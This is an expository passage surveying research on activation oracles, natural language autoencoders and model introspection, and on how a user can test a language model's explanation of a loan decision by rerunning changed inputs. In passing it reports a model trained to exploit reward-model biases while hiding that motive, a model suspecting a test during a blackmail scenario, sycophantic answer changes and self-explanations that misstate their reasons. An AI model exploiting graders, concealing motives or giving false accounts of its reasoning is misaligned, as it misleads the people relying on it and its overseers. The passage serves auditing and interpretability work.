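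Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed tests that an activation oracle couldn't solve from the nearby text. They gave Qwen 3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one with an essential fact missing. They took 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions. The model's internal state should have differed between the versions even though the words were the same, because it couldn't solve the incomplete problem. The oracle gave both versions the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases. It never identified the missing fact, and when the problem was complete, it still reported missing information 59% of the time.

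The oracle did no better at predicting the answer to a sum before the model wrote it. It gave "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the right answer was 138 or −8369. In another experiment, the researchers edited a model's earlier reasoning so that it would change its conclusion for a different reason. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its explanation, the new reason repeated a keyword from the text just before the activations it received.

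An oracle can also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the activations. An oracle asked whether Qwen was hiding information about politically censored topics sometimes did better without activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running every evaluation once without activations to detect this. A loan oracle would need the same control, since a language model can name income as a factor in lending without reading any activations.

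The oracles were useful in at least one test. When the researchers pushed the target model slightly towards a pirate persona, the oracle detected the change before a language model could detect it from the text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think some of the poor results came from how the oracles were tested. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test of whether the target model had tailored its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But it leaned further towards "Yes" on the tailored answer in 83% of random pairs of one tailored and one untailored answer. Jakkli and colleagues had found only 60% by the same measure, on 20 cases, so the bias towards "No" can't explain the whole disagreement.

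The quality of the oracle's answers also depends on how many activations it reads. When Bauer and colleagues asked it why a model was about to change course, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B's score with the full text. A user who asks about a single token may therefore get a much worse answer than the oracle could give from more activations.

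Better training data also helped. Bauer and colleagues wrote questions about what the model would reason next, so that the oracle couldn't easily answer them from the text so far. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. However, in an early trial, a model that read the preceding text instead of the activations did about as well. They don't treat that trial as strong evidence, but this comparison matters most to someone deciding whether to use an oracle.

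They also asked the same question ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On the Taboo game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases. Checking for agreement would not catch a consistent mistake, such as answering "10" to every sum.

### Blind spots for particular concepts

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on activations from the exact model it will explain can make the oracle worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five hidden words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained an oracle on each copy and one on the original model. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the hidden word, for the models that gave helpful hints and had been fine-tuned only on the game.

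| The oracle learned from | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model had trouble reporting "leaf" but could still report "moon", even when one target model was hiding both. On target models trained to refuse requests for the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

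A simple classifier could still identify the hidden word from the oracle's activations, so the information had not been lost. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuning from some of the oracle's middle layers, the oracle gave the right word a higher probability. The fault therefore seems to arise when the oracle turns this information into words. The oracle may learn to ignore a concept that is present in every training example because the concept never helps it tell one example from another.

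This could be a serious problem for the loan applicant. If a lender's model represents an applicant's postcode in nearly everything it computes, an oracle trained on that model might learn to leave postcodes out of its explanations. The experiment covered only five words and one small model, so it doesn't show how common such omissions are. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on the original model and applied it to fine-tuned versions, which avoids this cause of omissions.

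The Taboo scores also vary too much between studies to rely on any single figure. An oracle named the word 21% of the time in the first study, 46.6% in Bauer and colleagues' study and 94% in this one. The studies used different target models, prompts and activations, each of which can change the score substantially.

### Natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, learns without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with a frozen target model and two more copies of it. The *verbalizer* receives one activation and writes a description. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one being studied, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and z the description, training tries to minimise

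loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and learns to favour the ones that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the current descriptions.

The *fraction of variance explained* compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

fraction explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

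For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Two untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads pieces of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This warm start brings the fraction explained to 0.3–0.4, and further training on the reconstruction loss raises it to 0.6–0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries, which are one model's guesses about another, introduce unknown biases. The verbalizer's descriptions keep the summaries' style throughout training.

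#### Descriptions without a question

An NLA takes only an activation as input, so the applicant can't ask it whether her postcode mattered. It can support an interactive explanation only if another explainer uses it, choosing which tokens to examine, reading the descriptions, and deciding what they imply about her question.

Generating descriptions without a question can be an advantage. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. These mentions led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. An investigator with an oracle would have had to think of asking about Russian. The unprompted mentions are also better evidence,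 because a question about Russian would have suggested the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this problem when they fine-tuned verbalizers to answer questions. Rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by about 10%. The fine-tuned verbalizers also confidently made up answers, and the false answers were harder to recognise because they were built around the question. For example, a user who asks "did my postcode matter?" has already mentioned the postcode, so the model can include it in a guess.

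### Do the descriptions match what the model does?

The most direct evidence comes from editing a description and seeing whether the target model's behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", which the model then used as its rhyme. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, also changing "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the target model's activation at the end of the line.

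This worked about half the time. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a different layer.

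The rhyme result has a simple alternative explanation. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" without altering any plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the share of odd numbers more than a random change to the activation did. But the model's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

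Both experiments show that parts of a description can correspond to something the model uses. They don't show that a given sentence is true, because the researchers changed every mention of the rabbit or the reward together.

#### The auditing benchmark

NLAs also helped an auditing agent investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained that model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score models' answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The agent had to find the motive behind these habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of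 the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals.

That is a real improvement on a hard task, although the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. It is weaker evidence that the NLA read the motive from the activations, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation. It had therefore already learned about the invented study and may have supplied some of that knowledge itself. The source of the clue may not matter to an auditor, but it should matter to someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer.

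An NLA's failure to detect something is also weak evidence that it is absent. In a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens per response. But even the NLA's descriptions of the tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

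### Confabulation and the limits of reconstruction

NLA descriptions often contain specific claims that are false. One description of the carrot couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the text. To study such confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract claims from descriptions and check them against the original text. Claims about general themes were true more often than specific ones. One description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, gave the correct subject but named a source the passage didn't mention.

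They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. This suggests how confabulation can persist through training. A wrong title about Korean history still indicates that the activation concerns Korean history, so it can reduce the loss even though it would mislead a reader. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstructions improved.

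*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) develops this into a general objection: a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly, just as a shelf mark leads to the right book without revealing its plot. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection in its title. Chalnev had independently built a similar system in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, and its descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple classifiers were better than the system at detecting what the same activations contained. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirmed that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

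The reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions, not on a secret code in their wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the fraction of variance explained fell only slightly. This test can't detect confabulation, because a false description also keeps its meaning when it is reworded or translated.

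These checks test claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. A claim about the model's reasoning, such as "The model is inclined to reject her because of the area", can't be checked this way because no document contains the right answer. If descriptions often get the text wrong, there is little reason to assume that they get the reasoning right.

### What it costs to train and run these explainers

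Fine-tuning an activation oracle takes much less computing than training an NLA. The papers give these figures, in hours on a single graphics processor (GPU):

| Explainer | Target model | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 10 hours (H100) |
| Oracle, Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 12 hours (H100) |
| Oracle, Karvonen and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 90 hours (H200) |
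| Oracle, Bersia and Gaintseva | Qwen3-8B | 18 hours (A100) |
| NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 576 hours (H100) |

The last figure is a day and a half on 16 processors, excluding the warm start. That is about 21 processor-hours per billion parameters, compared with about 1.3 for Karvonen and colleagues' oracles. At $3 per processor-hour, the smallest oracle would cost $30 to train and the NLA about $1,700. Even $1,700 is modest for a lender with many customers, though an NLA for a much larger commercial model would cost far more.

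Developers may not have to train a new NLA for every small update to a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions, with little loss in variance explained.

Running an NLA can be the bigger expense. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and there is one activation per token of the transcript at the chosen layer. A transcript of n tokens therefore needs about 500n tokens of description. No company lists a price for this, but Sonnet 5.5's rate of $10 per million written tokens gives a rough idea:

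| What the NLA describes | Tokens it writes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One token of the loan application | 500 | $0.005 |
| 50 tokens sampled from a response | 25,000 | $0.25 |
| Every token of the fourteen-question conversation | 3.2 million | $32 |
| Every token of a 10,000-token transcript | 5 million | $50 |

The conversation itself cost about six cents, and describing all of it would cost roughly 500 times as much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider a full reading impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. These prices also cover only one layer, and an NLA's explanations can differ depending on the layer chosen. In the auditing experiment, explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer never included the hidden motive, though they did include individual biases.

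An oracle is much cheaper to question because it can take many activations at once and give one short answer. If it read 100 tokens, including the placeholders, and wrote 50, the answer would cost less than a tenth of a cent at the same rates. But the user would have to know what to ask. NLAs, like bulk labelling of neurons, don't need a question, so they can describe things nobody has asked about yet.

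*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a free public NLA service for two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. The service allows 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that rate, describing every token of the fourteen-question conversation would take nearly three and a half hours.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

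A separate explainer would be less necessary if the target model could describe its own activations. The planted-concept tests mentioned earlier are meant to test whether it can. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a prompt that asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The model passes the stricter version of the test only if it says that it noticed a thought and names the right concept.

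In one successful example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers planted the concept of "all caps" in Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported an injected thought immediately, before it had written anything that the concept could have influenced, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Researchers later found that open models confuse planted concepts with strange prompts, which leaves doubt about what such a model is detecting.

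A model's denial may be even less informative than its report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked later, the model nearly always denied that anything had happened, with a detection rate of only 0.3%. But the researchers found clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers, when they used the logit lens, a method that estimates which word a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. When they first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

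After reading the document, the model was also better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had planted. The information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, about a third of the 3.17 bits needed to identify nine equally likely concepts perfectly. This effect could improve interactive explanations, but it is also a problem, because a loan applicant could get a different account of the model's internal state depending on what someone had told the model earlier about its own abilities.

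#### Verbalizable representations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) proposes that a model can put only part of its internal state into words. The team looked for that part with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian measures how much each output changes after a small change in each input. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026) explains that the lens averages an activation's effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it never writes them.

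The team calls the resulting set of representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places it in a band of intermediate layers. The J-space is compared with a theory of the human brain in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. Once "France" is active in the J-space, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

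If this account is right, some omissions in self-explanations are not dishonest. A model might use an applicant's postcode through automatic processing that never reaches the J-space, and so be unable to report it. Verbalizers could miss it too, since they start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry about hidden triggers that a model responds to but can't describe. Resubmitting the application with a different postcode could still reveal the postcode's influence.

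## How a user can check an explanation, and what the check costs

Anyone who can submit the same input twice can test a language model's explanation of its own decision, even through an ordinary chat window. A thorough test of one claim uses about 37 times as many tokens as the fourteen-question conversation did with caching, but costs less than 50 cents at late-2026 prices. A bigger obstacle is that people often don't check, and the most natural check, asking the model whether it is sure, works poorly.

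### Turning an explanation into a test

Suppose a language model rejects a loan application and then writes, "Your postcode played no role." Someone with access to the model can test this in five steps:

1. Turn the explanation into a claim that could fail. Here, the claim is that the model would still reject the application if it had a different postcode and everything else stayed the same.
2. Write down this prediction, and the result that would count against it, before running anything.
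3. Change one item in the application.
4. Submit the changed application in a new session, with the same instructions as before and no trace of the earlier conversation.
5. Submit the unchanged application several times as well, to see how much the decision varies by itself.

Some explanations fail at the first step:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your postcode played no role" | Rejection at any postcode | Approvals at other postcodes but not at hers |
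| "Your income was too low" | Approval at a much higher income | Rejection at every income |
| "I weighed your whole profile" | None | None |

Someone who gets the third kind of answer should ask for something more specific, such as the lowest income at which the model would have approved the loan.

Writing the prediction down matters because it is easy to find a new reason afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a model that answered "No" to two versions of a question and switched arguments to justify each answer. The paper gives several reasons to doubt that the arguments changed only because the different wording led the model to different facts.

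The check needs repeating because identical inputs can produce different outputs and different self-explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point. It also helps to ask for the explanation again in a few new sessions. If the model attributes a decision to income in one session and to existing debts in another, the user has little reason to rely on either explanation.

### How many postcodes to try

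One changed postcode is weak evidence. If the model would decide differently at a share p of postcodes, the chance that n random swaps all leave the decision unchanged is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table shows the bound when no swap changes the decision. Each swap is paired with a run of the unchanged application. Each run takes 2,000 input tokens, and the prices are Sonnet 5.5's before caching.

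| Swaps | The true rate could still be | Runs | Input tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 40 | 80,000 | $0.16 |
| 60 | 5% | 120 | 240,000 | $0.48 |
| 300 | 1% | 600 | 1.2 million | $2.40 |

After 20 swaps without a change, the model could still treat one postcode in seven differently. That bound applies only to postcodes like those in the sample, so 20 postcodes from one wealthy suburb don't test how the model treats poorer areas. If the form also names the town, the user should change it with the postcode so that the two match. If the model would reject the application under almost any conditions, the test could miss a postcode effect that would decide a borderline case.

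When a user changes the postcode and the loan decision changes, the postcode isn't always the cause, because a model can give different answers to the same input. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how 12 models made yes/no judgements about code, online comments and meals. In pilot tests that repeated the same inputs, 95.9% of answers matched the most common one. If a loan model varied that much, two identical applications would get different decisions about 8% of the time. A user who submitted twenty pairs of applications, differing only in postcode, would then see at least one mismatch about four times in five, even if the postcode had no effect.

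Comparing totals is therefore better than comparing individual pairs. If the model rejects all 60 unchanged applications but approves 6 of the 60 changed ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions). With 5 approvals, p would be just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test with 60 swaps reads 240,000 tokens, compared with 6,480 for the cached conversation, but it costs only about eight times as much because most of the conversation's price was for writing answers, and each decision in the test is a single word. Caching could reduce the 48 cents to about 5 if the postcode is among the last 100 tokens, because all 120 runs would then begin with the same 1,900 tokens, which cost $0.10 per million to reuse. The last 100 tokens of each run would still cost the full $2 per million, which accounts for about half of the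 5 cents. If the model writes 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens before each decision, the test costs $1.20 more.

A user with only a chat window mainly needs time to check an explanation. At a minute per run, 120 runs take two hours. Ten pairs of runs take 20 minutes, but if no decision changes, the user can rule out only change rates above 26%.

### Why each run needs a new session

In Temkit's main experiment, models judged each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. Models became more likely to give whichever answer had been more common, with the chance of a "no" changing by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier questions had as much effect as fifty, so keeping the conversation short doesn't prevent this. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's answers had already varied, which suggests that borderline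 loan applications would be especially vulnerable.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Temkit couldn't classify about 7% of the replies as yes or no. If those replies are counted in the least favourable way, the effect almost disappears.

A model may also repeat an earlier decision because that decision is still visible in the chat. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to keep its earlier answer when that answer was visible. The tendency was much weaker when the model was told that a different model had written the answer. If a user changes the postcode in the original chat and gets another rejection, the model may only be repeating its first decision.

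Conversation history can affect more than yes/no answers. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) tested requests for an email or announcement about a personnel decision. When the request opened a new conversation, five models wrote the text in all 130 runs. But after a conversation that had favoured the opposite decision, Claude wrote it in only 2 of 15 runs, and in none of 15 when the user had wavered. Other models behaved differently, and the experiment measured whether models followed instructions, not whether their explanations were accurate. Still, it shows that a test inside an old conversation could mislead the user. If the chat service remembers earlier conversations, the user should turn that feature off too.

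### Why "Are you sure?" is a weak check

Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no new evidence and doesn't run the application again. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this question alone made models change 4% to 11% of their answers. When users asserted something false, the models changed 15% to 34% of their answers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of a model's explanations are true, and that when a user asks "Are you sure?" the model withdraws 10% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. If it stands by an explanation, the chance that the explanation is true rises only from 80% to 84%. If it withdraws the explanation, there is still a 57% chance that it was true.

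A question that reveals the user's opinion can make the answer less reliable. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. *SWAY* (2026) describes earlier research which found that expressions such as "I'm sure" and "I think" can change a model's output, and that objections citing a source are the most likely to change its answer. An applicant who writes "I read that lenders always use postcodes" may therefore be told, falsely, that their postcode affected the decision.

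Training may not remove this problem soon. The method in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) made models 15 to 17 percentage points less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested in the question, but only 0 to 4 points less likely to give way to a follow-up challenge.

#### Asking about the reason directly

These studies measured changes in answers, and there is less evidence on explanations. The evidence closest to the postcode case is a small pilot in *BiAxisBias* (2026), which tested three models on five stereotypes. The models rejected the stereotype all 15 times when asked about it directly, but chose the stereotyped option 14 times when they had to pick between two options in a short scenario. Researchers then asked follow-up questions about these choices, and every answer denied the stereotype.

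The researchers picked these five stereotypes because the two formats gave different results for them, so the pilot doesn't show how common the pattern is. They also warn against calling it a change of opinion, since choosing what a character in a scenario did is different from stating a view. But the pilot does suggest that a user who asks "Did you hold my area against me?" could get a denial whether or not the area mattered.

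A follow-up question can also produce a specific false reason. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a reason into a model's reasoning and later asked why it had left something out of its answer. In one example, the model's explanation for omitting Coca-Cola was that the brand isn't globally influential, but the inserted reason concerned health.

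Wording unrelated to the question can affect what a model reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at each step. The models could use a tool described as restoring "equilibrium", but it didn't help with the task. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points right after they used it, although none of the runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. Self-explanations could be sensitive to wording in the same way, although these ratings are not reasons for a decision.

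Kim and colleagues are more hopeful about persistent questioning, and argue that a deceptive model would struggle to stay consistent through a long, probing conversation. That may be true, but an honest model can also contradict itself under pressure. A contradiction is a good reason to run the application again, but on its own it doesn't show which statement was false.

### Do people check?

People rarely question how a language model reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants requested sources in 17.5% of the follow-ups they typed after reading an answer, asked how the model had arrived at its answer in 3.5%, and pointed out an inconsistency in its explanation in 1.5%. A source gives the reader something to check, which an explanation alone may not. The main result of the 2025 experiment, as Welzel and Vincent (2026) summarise it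 in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, was that explanations increased trust in correct and incorrect answers alike, while clickable sources helped people tell them apart.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make this a general rule. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the system's answer. They reviewed 29 experimental tasks and asked whether people working with the system did better than either did alone:

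| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Tasks | People and system together did better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did just as well with only the system's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The pattern is striking, even though Fok and Weld made the yes/no judgement about verification themselves, which leaves some room for fitting the theory to the results.

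Lending is one of the tasks where they found that explanations didn't allow verification. A loan officer can't tell from a chart whether an applicant will repay. Running the application again only tests whether the explanation describes the model accurately, not whether the model is right about the applicant. A rerun is therefore more useful to someone who suspects discrimination than to an officer who wants to make better loans.

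#### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain. In five studies, 731 participants had to find the right exit from a maze with advice from a simulated AI system, whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the system's suggested path. When the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

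Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes but not in the easy or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to follow and worked no better than no explanation. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent also reduced over-reliance. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

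False explanations from language models don't come with such an obvious sign of error. A chat system could provide a similar sign by automatically running the changed application and showing the two decisions side by side, so the user would only have to notice that they differed.

Users may not check an explanation even when checking takes little effort. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes Wharton School research in which people tended to adopt AI answers without thinking critically about them. This helped when the answers were right and hurt when they were wrong. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the research included 1,372 people and used short logic puzzles, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost £1.10 and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Checking an answer to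 that puzzle takes a few seconds.

#### Making people think first

Another approach is to design the system to make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people who were trying to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals. Participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. When the simulated AI was wrong, people in these conditions replaced the ingredient it suggested replacing 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately.

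They chose the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for people who saw the explanation immediately and 49% for people who worked without AI. In a further analysis, the designs clearly helped people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks, but not those who don't.

Later results are mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, giving people only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance in tasks such as finding the shortest route through a network. But *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) found that similar designs didn't reduce the damage from false suggestions when people wrote replies with a language model's help.

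*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts closer to interactive explanations. Its 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, and another had to consider what would happen if a step changed. The "what if" group accepted flawed work most often and the assumptions group least often, but neither group's rate differed significantly from that of people who got no prompt. A separate analysis that adjusted for differences between participants found that the assumptions group judged the work less accurately than people with no prompt, so the study doesn't settle which prompt is better.

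Participants in the "what if" group imagined the result of a change instead of running the changed plan, and people can easily imagine the result they already expect.

### Who can run which checks

A rejected applicant usually can't run the lender's model. If she pastes her form into her own chat assistant, she tests the assistant's decisions, which may differ from the lender's. She would have to ask the lender to run the test or find an auditor with access. The checks available to other people also depend mostly on what they can reach:

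| Who | What they can run | What they may not be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone using a chat assistant for their own decision | A few changed and unchanged inputs in new chats | Small effects, or the effect of hidden instructions |
| A developer with a programming interface | Hundreds of paired runs with fixed instructions and settings | Activations, if another company runs the model |
| An outside auditor with the lender's cooperation | Paired runs on many real applications | Whether the lender uses the same model and instructions in practice |

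A developer can sometimes detect effects that don't change the decision. Temkit found that conversation history gradually shifted the probability of each answer, so a yes/no result can hide part of the effect. If the provider reports these probabilities, the developer can see whether a new postcode lowers the chance of approval from 40% to 30%, even though rejection is the more likely decision both times.

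An auditor can test how often the postcode matters across the lender's applicants by swapping it once on each of 300 forms. The applicant's sixty swaps on her own form show only how often it matters for her. If none of the 300 decisions changes, the rate is probably below about 1%. The input tokens for this test cost $2.40. The auditor should also rerun some past applications and compare the results with the lender's records, to check that the same model made the original decisions.

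### Checking with a second model

A second language model can turn an explanation into predictions, write the changed applications and submit them, which could make a two-hour test almost effortless for the user. But it can make mistakes, such as changing the applicant's job along with her postcode. An ordinary program can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the two versions of the form, and can also count the approvals and rejections.

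The second model should run the target model when it can, rather than predict the target's decision. In their January study, Hong and Roth found that language models acting as predictors tended to predict the target's original answer, especially when they had no explanation to read. Mayne and colleagues' predictors had often made the opposite mistake and expected the answer to change.

Longer outputs are harder to check because someone has to judge whether two letters or summaries differ in the way the explanation implied. A language model can do this, but information it already has can influence its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five small open models judged material with false labels and then received the true ones. Under two of the methods tested, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, while a third method reduced this to 5% to 22%. The models also rewrote much of their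 explanations even when their verdicts stayed the same.

The second model should therefore see the two outputs in random order, without the explanation or any sign of which application had the new postcode. It should also judge each pair in a new session, since Temkit's results suggest that a run of "no difference" verdicts would make another more likely. If each pair takes 800 input tokens and 100 output tokens, judging 60 pairs adds about 16 cents at Sonnet 5.5's prices. A person should still read some of the pairs, because a second model trained on similar text may accept the same false explanation.
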